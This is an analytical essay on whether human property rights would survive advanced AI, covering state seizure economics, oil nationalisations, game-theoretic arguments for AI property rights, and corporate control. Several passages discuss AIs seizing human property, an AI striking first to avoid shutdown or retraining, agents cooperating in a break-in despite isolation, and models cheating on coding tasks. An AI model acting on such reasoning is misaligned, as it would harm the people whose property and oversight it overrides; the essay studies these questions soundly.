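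Borretti accepts that states which respect property have done better than states which confiscate it, because people create the wealth and stop trying when they expect to lose it. But Borretti argues that an aligned AI would keep working after the state took its output, as bees do after a beekeeper takes their honey. The crux for Borretti is the political power of the rich, which the essay claims is smaller than people think, while conceding that one post will not convince everyone. Borretti also allows that an economy in which people still had useful jobs might outperform one run only by AI.

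The essay's argument about owners depends mostly on the assumptions that production would continue almost unchanged after the seizure and that the AIs would obey whoever the state installs. The essay also predicts that officials would later lose control to AI themselves, but the argument about owners does not depend on that prediction.

### When seizure would pay

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first assumption. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and the state collects 30 in tax. If it seizes everything and output falls by $F$, it gets $100-F$, so it gains only if

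$$100-F>30$$

which means that output has to fall by less than 70 per cent. If output falls by 80 per cent, the state ends up with 20 and would have done better to go on taxing. If output barely falls, the state more than triples its income.

The rule overstates what a government gains by seizing property, as Russia's case shows. Before the First World War, the Russian government's revenue was about 17 per cent of national income, so by this rule it would have gained by seizing everything unless output fell by more than 83 per cent. Output fell by 54 per cent between 1917 and 1921, and the government was still desperate for resources. The rule counts all the remaining output as the government's gain, but a state that takes a whole harvest has to give back enough food and seed for the next one.

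In an automated economy, the equivalent cost is replacing old machines and building new ones. If owners used to spend $C$ a year on this, and a state that taxes $T$ has to take over the spending, the condition becomes

$$100-F-C>T$$

If $T$ is 30 and $C$ is 40, the state gains by seizing property only if output falls by less than 30 per cent. The table gives the fall in output at which the state would break even.

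| Tax the state already collects | If owners' spending is ignored | If the state takes over spending of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 30 | 70% | 30% |
| 60 | 40% | 0% |

In the last case, the state already collects everything left after the machines are paid for, so it would gain nothing more by seizing property. With a tax of 30 and no fall in output, which is Borretti's case, seizure would double what the state has to spend, from 30 to 60. That is still a strong temptation, though a smaller one than tripling its income.

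The answer also depends on how much seizure slows growth. Suppose the economy would have grown by 20 per cent a year under private ownership but grows by only 10 per cent after the seizure. The state collects 60 in the first year instead of 30 in tax, but after eight years the tax would have brought in as much each year, and from then on it would have brought in more. If seizure lowered growth only from 20 to 19 per cent, the tax would take about 83 years to catch up. A government that expects a long boom therefore has to consider how much its own conduct contributes to it, though a government that expects to be out of office in four years may not.

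### What happened when governments seized oil

Oil gives the best existing evidence on property that needs few workers. An oil field keeps producing with a small staff, and most of its value cannot leave the country. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied when governments nationalised oil companies between 1960 and 2006. An earlier version, whose design they described on the economics site VoxEU, covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002.

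Governments were more likely to seize foreign-owned oil producers when the oil price was high and their countries' institutions were weak, according to a study of all such seizures in the period it covered. The study measured the oil price against its long-run trend and used two ratings of institutions, one for how democratic a country was and one for how tightly other bodies could constrain its leaders. It compared each country with itself in other years, which ruled out explanations based on fixed features such as location. Most of the seizures came in the 1970s. They almost stopped in the 1980s and 1990s, when oil was cheaper, and returned when the price rose again in the 2000s.

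A high price can make it profitable for a state to seize a field it would run badly. Suppose a field normally earns a profit of 100 a year, which the state taxes at 30 percent, and the profit would fall to 20 a year if the state ran it. In normal times the state would lose 10 a year by seizing the field. Then the price jumps and this year's profit is 400. If the field keeps running well for the first year after seizure, the state gets 400 instead of 120 in tax. The extra 280 would cover 28 years of losing 10 a year.

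The question in VoxEU's account is why such a government doesn't simply raise the tax when the price is high. A contract could set this out in advance, but the government both signs and enforces the contract, so the company cannot rely on its promise. As FREE Policy Briefs describes, companies have adapted to this risk by backloading their contracts, pushing the government's benefits into later years so that it always has something to lose.

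AI profits might be about as large as those from an oil boom, but oil booms are usually temporary. If everyone expects AI profits to be larger next year, and seizing the property would damage them, a government has more reason to wait. The temptation to seize would be greatest when profits are near their peak, or in an emergency, when next year's profits seem not to matter.

Stroebel and van Benthem (2013) studied 2,468 contracts in 38 countries in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* and found that seizure was also more likely where the country had its own expertise in producing oil. This supports Borretti, because a government that controlled an AI able to run an oil field or a chip factory would have that kind of expertise.

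*Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014) compares the five years before and after oil seizures in Algeria, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. Output per worker, measured against the American oil industry, fell by 30 to 60 per cent. This was partly because the state companies hired many local workers without producing more oil, but the departure of skilled foreigners also mattered a great deal. In Algeria, where seizures began in 1967, the foreign share of managers and engineers fell from 98 per cent in 1962 to 28 per cent in 1971. A government would avoid that loss if the engineers were AI systems that obeyed their new owner.

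Venezuela also suffered before it had seized anything. Oil companies there began to cut exploration in 1957, eighteen years before nationalisation, and Çakır Melek attributes this to their expectation that the government would eventually take over. In her model, nationalisation reduced total profits by 65 per cent between 1961 and 1980. A state that already took half the profits would lose by this, because the 35 per cent that remained would be less than its original share. The model also implies that a sudden seizure would have done less harm in the long run than one the companies expected. Governments that plan a seizure therefore have a reason to hide it, so investors can take little reassurance from a government's silence.

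Between 1970 and 1976, more than 35 countries seized operations that had produced over 70 per cent of the world's oil in 1970. Mahdavi (2014) found that leaders were more likely to nationalise once other countries had done so, perhaps because each then stood out less. But the owners were mostly foreign companies, whose shareholders had no vote in the countries that seized their assets. The evidence therefore applies best to a foreign investor in an AI company, such as the German pension fund with a stake in an American data centre. It is weaker evidence about how a government would treat its own citizens' shares, especially in a country with strong courts.

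### Requisition in wartime

Borretti expects property rights to break in a war, and governments have overridden owners in wartime. In April 1944 American soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office because the company had defied a labour ruling. But the government took control of the business without taking its shares, and returned control in 1945. Britain and the United States mostly got what they needed from private firms through contracts, regulation and taxes. From 1940 Britain taxed profits above their prewar level at 100 per cent, though it promised to repay part of the money after the war.

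So even a war for national survival did not lead these two governments to dispossess the rich in general. But they needed the owners' help. American companies lent executives to run war production, and nobody else knew how to convert a car factory to make tanks. A government with AI managers could do without that help, so we can't tell from the 1940s what an automated state would do. The period does show that a government can direct production without owning it. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has let American presidents make companies fill military orders ahead of others, which would have given Borretti's generals their missiles without changing who owned the companies.

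The best-known limit on requisition in the United States comes from the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, to prevent a strike that he feared would cut off the supply of weapons. The companies' presidents stayed to run the mills for the government. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president could not do this without authority from Congress. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

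Truman obeyed the Court even though it had no soldiers to enforce its decision. The justices asked who had the power to order a seizure, not whether the mills needed their owners, so the question would be the same if robots made the steel. But AI could change how easily a president could ignore the answer. In Borretti's story, the AI at Raytheon accepts its new directors at once. An AI trained by its developers to follow the law could also be called "aligned", but it might first check whether a court or a statute supported the change, and refuse if neither did.

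Courts can stop a ruler who acts alone, but they are much weaker when the legislature agrees with the ruler. The steel case left Congress free to authorise a seizure, although the American constitution would still require the government to pay just compensation. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government cover the losses of a coal mine it had taken over in 1943. British owners have less protection, because Parliament can change the rule afterwards. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The House of Lords ruled in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation, but Parliament cancelled the claim retrospectively with the War Damage Act 1965.

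### Other reasons to hold back

Investors' confidence would matter most while the economy was still being automated. A government that seized one AI company would frighten the owners of the others, who would still be deciding whether to build more data centres. The government could avoid this by seizing everything at once and having AI systems plan the new investment. Its success would then depend on the plans being good and on officials leaving prices and wages alone, since an obedient AI would carry out even a bad price order. The Bolsheviks made their shortages worse by fixing prices as well as taking property.

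Owners could also move some capital abroad. They could copy a model's weights to another country in hours and send chips by air, but they could not move a power station. A government could close the border before it acted, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, and those suppliers might refuse to deal with a government that had seized their citizens' shares. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, as Albrecht thinks possible, the seized stock would be worth 24 per cent of its original value after four years. Output would fall by less than that because old chips would keep running, but rival countries would be buying better ones. The threat of losing supply is much stronger against a small country than against one that can make everything itself.

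A government that only wants money can usually get it more easily through tax than by seizing property. Earlier research that Stroebel and van Benthem review found that taxes on oil companies' income hardly changed how much they drilled, while taxes on production and property lowered a field's lifetime output by about 5 to 6 per cent. Norway takes 78 per cent of oil profits, and companies still invest there. In the earlier illustration, a state that raised its tax from 30 to 55 would get nearly as much as it could by seizing the business, without arresting anyone or running the business itself. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will seize property for revenue, but owners would still lose most of the income from the shares they kept.

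Governments can also acquire shares without taxing or seizing them. *Equity as Tribute*, a working paper, examines firms whose profits depend heavily on government policy. Suppose a company is worth 100 if left alone and 80 if the government goes ahead with a harmful rule. If owning part of the company would make the government drop the rule, the owners could give it a fifth of their shares for free and be no worse off than under the rule, because four fifths of 100 is also 80. The paper points out that the owners' consent, though voluntary, therefore does not show that they benefited. It adds that a government able to create the threat itself can push the price it pays for the shares down to the legal minimum.

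None of this covers a government that wants control more than money. After winning a civil war in 82 BC, the Roman general Sulla published lists of his enemies, whom anyone could kill for a reward, and sold their estates. Wealthy men had reason to fear the lists even if they had not opposed him. In socialscience.international's *Nikhil Kalyanpur on State Power, Kleptocracy, & Global Finance*, Kalyanpur explains that would-be authoritarians still distrust billionaires because billionaires can pay for a coup, an opposition party or independent newspapers. Such rulers often start with media owners and move on to the largest industrial companies, hoping that everyone else will then obey. Kalyanpur thinks the United States is moving in this direction and calls its treatment of TikTok an expropriation. In 2024, Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban,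 and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

This motive does not fit well with Borretti's picture of owners who have no power, since a ruler has little reason to fear them. It better fits the years before full automation, when a billionaire's money can still hire people and buy influence. It also threatens some owners much more than others. The retired nurse with $200,000 in a fund cannot finance a coup, so no ruler would single her out. But her fund holds shares in the same companies as the billionaires, and a decree that transferred all of a company's shares to the state would take the fund's shares too.

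## Judging whether AI systems would respect human property

A government has practical reasons not to seize property, since doing so may lead to court rulings against it, drive away investors and reduce tax revenue. An AI system that no government could control would need its own reasons to respect property. Many AI researchers look for those reasons in the values that developers give it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that it would matter more for people and machines to share law than to share values.

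Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like to live among, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson compared the problem to choosing a country to move to. An emigrant looks for a place where her skills are worth something, goods are cheap and nobody will rob her, and she doesn't study opinion surveys about the inhabitants' values. Once robots are far more capable than people, we would be more like retirees, who have only their savings and mainly need their neighbours to respect those savings.

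Hanson acknowledged that the analogy holds only if robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves. Spanish officials are unlikely to confiscate a British pensioner's flat, partly because Spanish homeowners rely on the same registry and judges. If robots had one law for themselves and another for people, human property would depend on their goodwill, and therefore on their values. One reader of the post pointed out that engineers who can make robots value obedience to the law can presumably give them other values too. Hanson's idea is therefore most useful where engineers have failed to do either and the robots need some other reason to obey the law.

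### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi tries to supply that reason in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company behind *Life after work*, and so has a stake in the answer. He treats property as a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Such games often have a focal point, an option that everyone expects everyone else to choose. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because other drivers do, and Assadi argues that owners respect titles for much the same reason.

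Assadi's main example is Alaska. Excluding federal land, the state's wealth comes to roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and take about $3,000 for each of their own residents. They could also easily win a war against Alaska. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks Alaska is protected mainly by the consequences of such a seizure. Texans would wonder whether they were next, and people everywhere would work and invest less. He cites the collapse of Russian output under War Communism as evidence of how large that damage can be.

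He also argues that respect for property does not come from human instinct, so AIs could have it without sharing our instincts. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that hunter-gatherer bands typically force a skilled hunter to share his kill. If he refuses, they ridicule him, then shun him, and sometimes murder him. People later learned to tolerate large private fortunes because large economies work better that way.

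Assadi would give property rights to AIs with lasting goals, but not to current models. These AIs could refuse work, earn wages and own anything a person can own. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but a revolt could fail, and even if it succeeded, the AI could become the next target.

A rough calculation shows how strong this restraint could be. Suppose people own a share $h$ of all wealth, and seizing it would destroy a share $L$ of the total, because AIs would trade less and spend more on guarding what they have. The AIs start with $1-h$ and end with $1-L$, so as a group they gain only if

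$$L<h$$

If people own 10 per cent of all wealth, AIs as a group gain from seizing it only if the share of all wealth destroyed in the process, $L$, is less than 10 per cent. A single AI might still gain when the group loses, if it kept most of the seized wealth and other AIs bore most of the damage. $L$ could also be close to zero if every AI was confident that the seizures would stop with people.

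### Owners who produce nothing

Daniel Filan (2026), who interviewed Assadi for the podcast AXRP, thought the AIs might well be sure of that. Property is useful because it lets productive agents plan and invest. If people no longer produce anything, AIs could take their property without touching that of any productive agent. Alaskans, by contrast, still work, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place.

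Assadi replied that the AIs would eventually be in the same position as humans, owning property but no longer useful. Suppose three generations of AI share the work, and the newest proposes to seize the property of anyone who has stopped being useful. The oldest generation still does simple jobs, but it can expect to become obsolete, and by then it will have savings. It therefore has good reason to oppose the rule, and so does the middle generation.

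Developers might keep upgrading old AIs so that they never became obsolete. In that case, Assadi said, people might be able to upgrade themselves too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded. He also imagined a final generation of AI that nothing could surpass, doing 60 per cent of the work while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi expected the weaker AIs to go on strike if the strongest robbed the humans. Filan replied that the strongest could then destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of itself on their computers, whereas a conqueror of Alaska could not replace Alaskans with copies of himself. Assadi said the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first. He added that an economy would probably always need some small, cheap models for repetitive work, so destroying the existing ones would only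 mean building more.

These replies show that idle people could have allies, but those allies might protect only some kinds of property. AIs could agree to protect whatever an owner had earned by working. That rule would cover an obsolete AI's savings and the retired nurse's fund, but not inherited land or the shares of someone born after the last job had gone. Slave societies maintained a similar division for generations. In Virginia before the Civil War, a planter's title to land was secure, while the people he enslaved could legally own nothing. The AIs' fear of being the next to lose their property protects people only if the AIs cannot find a dividing line that they all trust.

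### If one AI has no equals

Assadi accepts that a single system able to outgrow the whole economy in days would have no equals to fear, and so no practical reason to leave human property alone. The route usually proposed to such a system is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software, the improved AIs do research faster, and the cycle speeds up without new chips. He puts the chance of this at 5 to 10 per cent.

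The estimate starts from a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. It depends on a number $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles how much research the same chips can do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

$$2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, ten of them take about 20 months and make the software a thousand times as efficient. If $r$ is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and the same ten doublings take more than 500 years.

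Researchers have found $r$ below 1 for soybean yields and between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Among the software estimates, Assadi most trusts the data on the chess program Stockfish, which give the lowest value. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that $r$ has been above 1 for AI in recent years. His final figure is much lower because developers were also adding chips and data during those years, and in a software explosion they would have to do without more chips or outside data.

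How far to lower the figure is a matter of judgement, and Assadi calls the existing estimates of $r$ extremely noisy. A reader who doubled his figure would still put the probability of an explosion below 50%.

Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually if there is no intelligence explosion, because their skills are so uneven. A model that solves olympiad problems may be bad at a task a child finds easy, so AIs and people will need each other for a while. During that time, AIs would come to hold property under human law and have a stake in keeping it. But this requires developers to let AIs into the economy. A model kept inside the laboratory would not earn wages or buy shares. If it got out, it would encounter the human economy suddenly, which Assadi considers the most dangerous situation.

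### If AIs coordinate better than people

Property rights help agents who cannot fully trust one another. If AIs could act together as one agent, they could take human property without any of them fearing that its own would be taken next. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would let them coordinate this well. According to bargaining theory, even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information from each other or cannot commit to keeping their promises. Some expect AIs to solve this by showing each other their code, but a neural network's weights reveal little about what it will do. AIs could also build a "treaty bot", a jointly designed machine that enforces a deal, but one party might hide a back door in it.

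Evidence from current systems is mixed on how well AIs can coordinate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had found a way to cooperate even though they were supposed to be isolated. But the high failure rates that Imas and colleagues cite suggest that groups of AIs still coordinate badly on many tasks. None of these agents could legally own anything, so they had no property of their own to lose.

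AIs might also exclude people, as people exclude animals, simply because we are so much worse at coordinating. Assadi answers with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace that we do not trade with ants because we cannot communicate with them. We would gladly pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if they understood the offer, and people do understand offers. Amazon also does not take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he could not run Amazon.

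Filan objected that pigs understand something like "don't kill me", and people kill them anyway, even though we may soon live alongside cleverer AIs that could copy our example. Assadi replied that pigs do not observe any such rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about the precedent they are setting, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Filan noted that people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and most of them are still not vegetarian. Knowing that one could be next is evidently a weak motive when the threat seems distant and the benefit is immediate.

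Finally, AIs could recognize only AIs' property rights simply because "AIs against humans" is an obvious way to divide the world. Assadi answers that most obvious divisions never lead to war, and that mixed groups of people and AIs could form just as easily. He thinks the division would become dangerous if people denied AIs all rights. In 1804, for example, after the slave revolution in Haiti, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

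### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, also proposes that AIs own property, but for a different reason. They use illustrative payoffs to model people and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Under present law, an AI's owner may shut it down or retrain it whenever its goals differ from the owner's, so an AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to strike first.

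| Before AIs can contract and own | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would each get if both held back.

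A peace treaty between humans and AI systems would not help, because if one side destroyed the other, the victim could not sue. But a court can enforce a small contract, such as one that exchanges computing time for a vaccine design. Salib and Goldstein assume that each such trade is worth 3 to each side and that the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001.

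| After AIs can contract and own | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People trade | People 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Only the payoff for mutual peace changes, rising from 3,000 to more than 5,000 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner therefore no longer yields more than trading does.

Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. If peace is worth 6,000, trading is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to trade. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to one in six. Salib and Goldstein think that a law granting AIs these rights would help by showing that people intend to trade.

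They leave out discounting, the fact that later gains are worth less than immediate ones, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* suggests that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only of patient players. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, even endless trading adds up to no more than

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which exceeds 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Suppose an AI faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown after every trade. It can expect about a thousand trades, worth 3,000, and would do better to attack. The right to own property is therefore worth little to an AI without some protection against being switched off, and Salib and Goldstein include the right to sue for damage in their proposal.

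Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence, and Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. In both cases each side had something to offer, which is also a condition of the model. They say that if human labour became worthless to AIs, trade in other resources could keep the peace only until those resources had gone to whoever valued them most. After that, AIs would again do best by seizing what people had left.

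They hope that human labour will keep some value for a long time. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which does every job better than people. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because they do not run on chips and their work frees chips to search for primes. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it would rather let them "starve in the dark". Barnett's work on wages showed that people also need the AI to pay them more than it would spend on running another copy of itself.

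Assadi's argument does not need anyone to hire people. The restraint comes from the AIs' dealings with one another, so it could protect a human population that lived entirely on dividends. A reader who expects human work to become worthless can therefore reject Salib and Goldstein's long-run conclusion and still accept his. Someone who expects a single dominant AI should doubt both, because Assadi's argument needs many AIs of different abilities, and Salib and Goldstein's model, though it has only one AI player, covers only AIs that could plausibly lose a war.

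### What conquerors took

*On Owning Galaxies* cites the Spanish seizure of Aztec gold as a warning. Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything. For example, members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands under the British and lost them only in 1948, after British rule ended. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Mongols, persuaded them not to turn northern China into pasture by pointing out that they could tax its farmers.

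In all these cases, the conquered people were still useful. The farmers paid taxes, and the nobles helped to govern and to collect the taxes. The survival of noble titles is also weak evidence of how everybody else fared. The Indigenous population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 to 90 per cent in the century after the conquest, mostly from disease. The closest precedents for idle human owners are places where the newcomers wanted the land and had little use for the people on it.

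The Cherokee are one such case. Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson, who wanted them to take up modern farming and give up the land they would no longer need, with Andrew Jackson, who expelled them. He considers the expulsion irrational as well as wrong, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers and fight. Historians draw less of a contrast between the two presidents. Anthony Wallace's *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999) describes Jefferson's policy as aimed at Indian land from the start. In 1803 Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see Indian leaders run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then "lop them off by a cession of lands". The year before, his administration had promised Georgia that it would end Indian title within the state. The Cherokee had also been farming since long before Jefferson's presidency.

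Belonging to a shared legal system did not protect the Cherokee from being driven off their land. By 1830 they had a written constitution, treaties with the United States and lawyers to defend them. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia still gave the land away by lottery. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty that the Cherokee government rejected, and in 1838 the army forced about 16,000 people west, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

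The expulsion also seems rational for the people who wanted it. Georgians got the land, while the federal government paid for the army. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) traces how northern bankers invested in land taken from Indigenous nations across the South. Those investors do not seem to have feared losing their own property, and white Americans went on buying, mortgaging and inheriting land as before. In the earlier calculation, $L$ was small because everyone could see whose property was at risk.

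Filan also concluded that one violation can set off others. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 39 per cent with 100 AIs and 92 per cent with 500. Assadi hoped that AIs would police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers, but they can do this only if they notice violations. Forethought points out that if someone conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years.

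Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which the stronger side gained by taking everything. He says the islanders had lost most of their technology during about 12,000 years of isolation, and the British could not negotiate because there was no authority to negotiate with. He thinks the situation between AIs and people would be different, because the gap between them would start small and they would share a legal system.

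Historians describe the negotiations differently. Settlers spread over the island's grasslands in the 1820s to raise sheep, and the war that followed killed more than 200 colonists and several hundred or more Aboriginal people. From 1830 the government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, travelled through the bush and persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they left under an agreement that the government then broke. In 1846 a group of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country freely. By then most of the people the government had moved to Flinders Island had died. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, but thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today, and in 1995 its parliament returned twelve areas of land to them.

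If Reynolds is right, Tasmania is a worse precedent for people than Assadi allows. The weaker side did negotiate, and it lost its land because nothing made the stronger side keep its word after the fighting stopped. Bargaining theorists would call this a commitment problem, and Assadi expects the same problem to keep AIs from uniting against us.

### When AIs own nearly everything lawfully

AIs could end up owning almost all property even if they respected everyone's property rights. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it funny that they expect charitable trusts to accumulate capital but do not consider that AIs might. He also doubts that private property would last at the scale of galaxies, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the assumption that it would "huge, bizarre, and unflagged".

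Assadi agrees about accumulation, and told Filan that AIs would control most property whatever we did, because they would earn more and invest what they earned. Suppose capital returns 20 per cent a year, AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest all their returns, and people spend half their returns and reinvest the rest. Even if the AIs earned no wages, they would own half of all wealth after about 53 years and 99 per cent after about 106. By then, people would be more than 20,000 times as rich as at the start.

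Such dilution would make theft less tempting. When people own only 1 per cent of total wealth, the AIs as a group gain from seizing it only if doing so destroys less than 1 per cent of the total. But that last 1 per cent might include the Earth's surface, which people need and which AIs could want for power stations. AIs that owned everything else could also try to buy it legally, or legally change the laws that protect it. Assadi himself puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights and about twice that if they do not. He also thinks that wars in which some people lose their property will continue.

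### AIs with no use for old titles

*On Owning Galaxies* accepts that many misaligned AIs might respect one another's property, just as countries follow international law because they would lose more by fighting. But it sees no reason for the AIs to include people, who would not be parties to the agreement. Assadi would say that no new agreement is needed, because AIs that had earned wages and bought shares under human law would already rely on that law. Either could be right, depending on whether AIs acquire property before they become powerful, because AIs that owned nothing would have no existing system to protect.

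The post adds that a superhuman AI could persuade people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. Jefferson's trading posts used nothing more sophisticated than credit to get Native Americans to cede land. Courts can already cancel contracts obtained by fraud or undue influence, but a judge would have to recognise the manipulation, and might well be relying on an AI to detect it.

A benevolent AI might ignore old titles too, because today's distribution of wealth is partly a matter of luck. If it divided American household wealth equally among adults, each would have about $696,000 on the UBS figures, several times what the median adult has now. The retired nurse would probably gain from that division, but she would probably lose if the AI divided the whole world's wealth equally among everyone. Either way, the AI would have overridden the old claims outside the law, so people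 could lose what they own even if AI is kind to them.

The commenter who expected AIs to follow a company's written specification also doubted that a chief executive could secretly rewrite it. The executive would first have to replace his alignment staff with loyal, highly competent people, then change every important model over several months without anyone telling the government. Others replied that models still cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their specifications. One pointed out that OpenAI, in its specification, tells its models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". An AI that obeyed the law and followed this rule would not steal the nurse's shares, but it would not stop another AI from stealing them either, so she would still need a court whose orders someone could carry out.

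## Checking whether legal title would still give owners control

An owner can lose the power to decide what happens to her property even if no government or AI system ever challenges her title. Shareholders in large companies have experienced a mild version of this for a century. There are too many of them to run the business together, so they leave it to managers.

### What Berle and Means found

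The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied this separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They looked up the largest shareholders of the 200 biggest American companies outside finance. Managers controlled 44 per cent of the companies because no shareholder owned enough shares to take charge. According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, Berle and Means concluded that shareholders are effectively passive and that their only real power is to sell their shares.

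Their main fear was theft by insiders, and they trusted the law to prevent it. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, explain why incentives would not be enough. Suppose a manager owns 5 per cent of a company's shares. If she spends a dollar of its money on a grander office that is worth 3 cents to her, she loses 5 cents as a shareholder, so she has a reason not to do it. If she moves the dollar to her own bank account, she still loses 5 cents but gains a dollar.

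From the 1970s, economists put more weight on private checks, such as boards, lenders, disclosure, and takeovers in which an outsider buys a badly run company and replaces its managers. In the 1980s, 143 of the 500 largest American companies lost their independence through such takeovers. Ma and Shleifer note that investors have usually got their money back, often with a good return, so ownership can be worth a lot without day-to-day control. But these checks work only if somebody other than the manager, such as a director, an auditor or a rival bidder, understands the business well enough to step in.

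### When the manager's checkers are also AI

Suppose one AI system runs a company in the retired nurse's fund, another advises its board, a third audits its accounts and a fourth casts the fund's votes. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) reports that the law professor Martin Petrin expects companies to go further and adopt "fused management", in which a single AI unit replaces both the managers and the board. Such a company would have no separate board to dismiss a bad manager.

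*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* argues for the opposite result. Owners delegate to managers because nobody can foresee every event. Once software can compute the right decision, managers need less discretion, and the gap between ownership and control narrows. This is plausible for reordering warehouse stock but less so for running a whole company, because investors cannot write a rule for every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita's remark that AI programmers have the same difficulty. Someone still has to choose the AI's goals and limits, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) warns that companies may leave these choices to suppliers' default settings and engineers' undocumented decisions. Control would then pass from the managers to people the shareholders did not elect and may not be able to identify.

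AI could weaken boards even while people still sit on them. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), Ferreira and Li model a chief executive who meets problems of varying difficulty and can ask the board for help. Asking raises her risk of dismissal because it reveals that she may not be good enough. In their basic set-up, half the time she meets a problem she cannot solve. If she can privately consult an AI that solves 80 per cent of those problems, she needs the board only 10 per cent of the time, and the board learns much less about her.

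Shareholders in the model respond by choosing a friendlier board, so that the chief executive will still consult it when she has to. This makes her harder to remove, which weakens a check on her power without anyone trying to weaken it. Giving the board its own AI helps, but it reverses the effect only if AI improves the directors' work considerably more than hers. This is theory, without data from real boards, and Ferreira and Li also find that AI which improves the chief executive's own skills makes the company more valuable.

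Shareholders' votes are already a loose check on management. Holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares skipped a 2025 vote on retention bonuses of $80 million each for its two top executives (Hunter, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, 2026). On 2 December 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, said that advisers running index funds may stop voting, abstain or pass the decision on (Almazora, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, 2026). They may also use mirror voting, which copies the split among the other shareholders.

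Suppose index funds own 40 per cent of a company and cast their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. A founder with 31 per cent of the shares then wins every vote, because she has more than half of the remaining 60 per cent. Letting the funds' investors decide how those shares are voted could give people more say, but only if they use it. Many would probably ask an AI how to vote. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, already complains that a few firms that advise on votes have outsized influence without owning shares (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). A widely used AI model could have the same kind of influence over far more votes.

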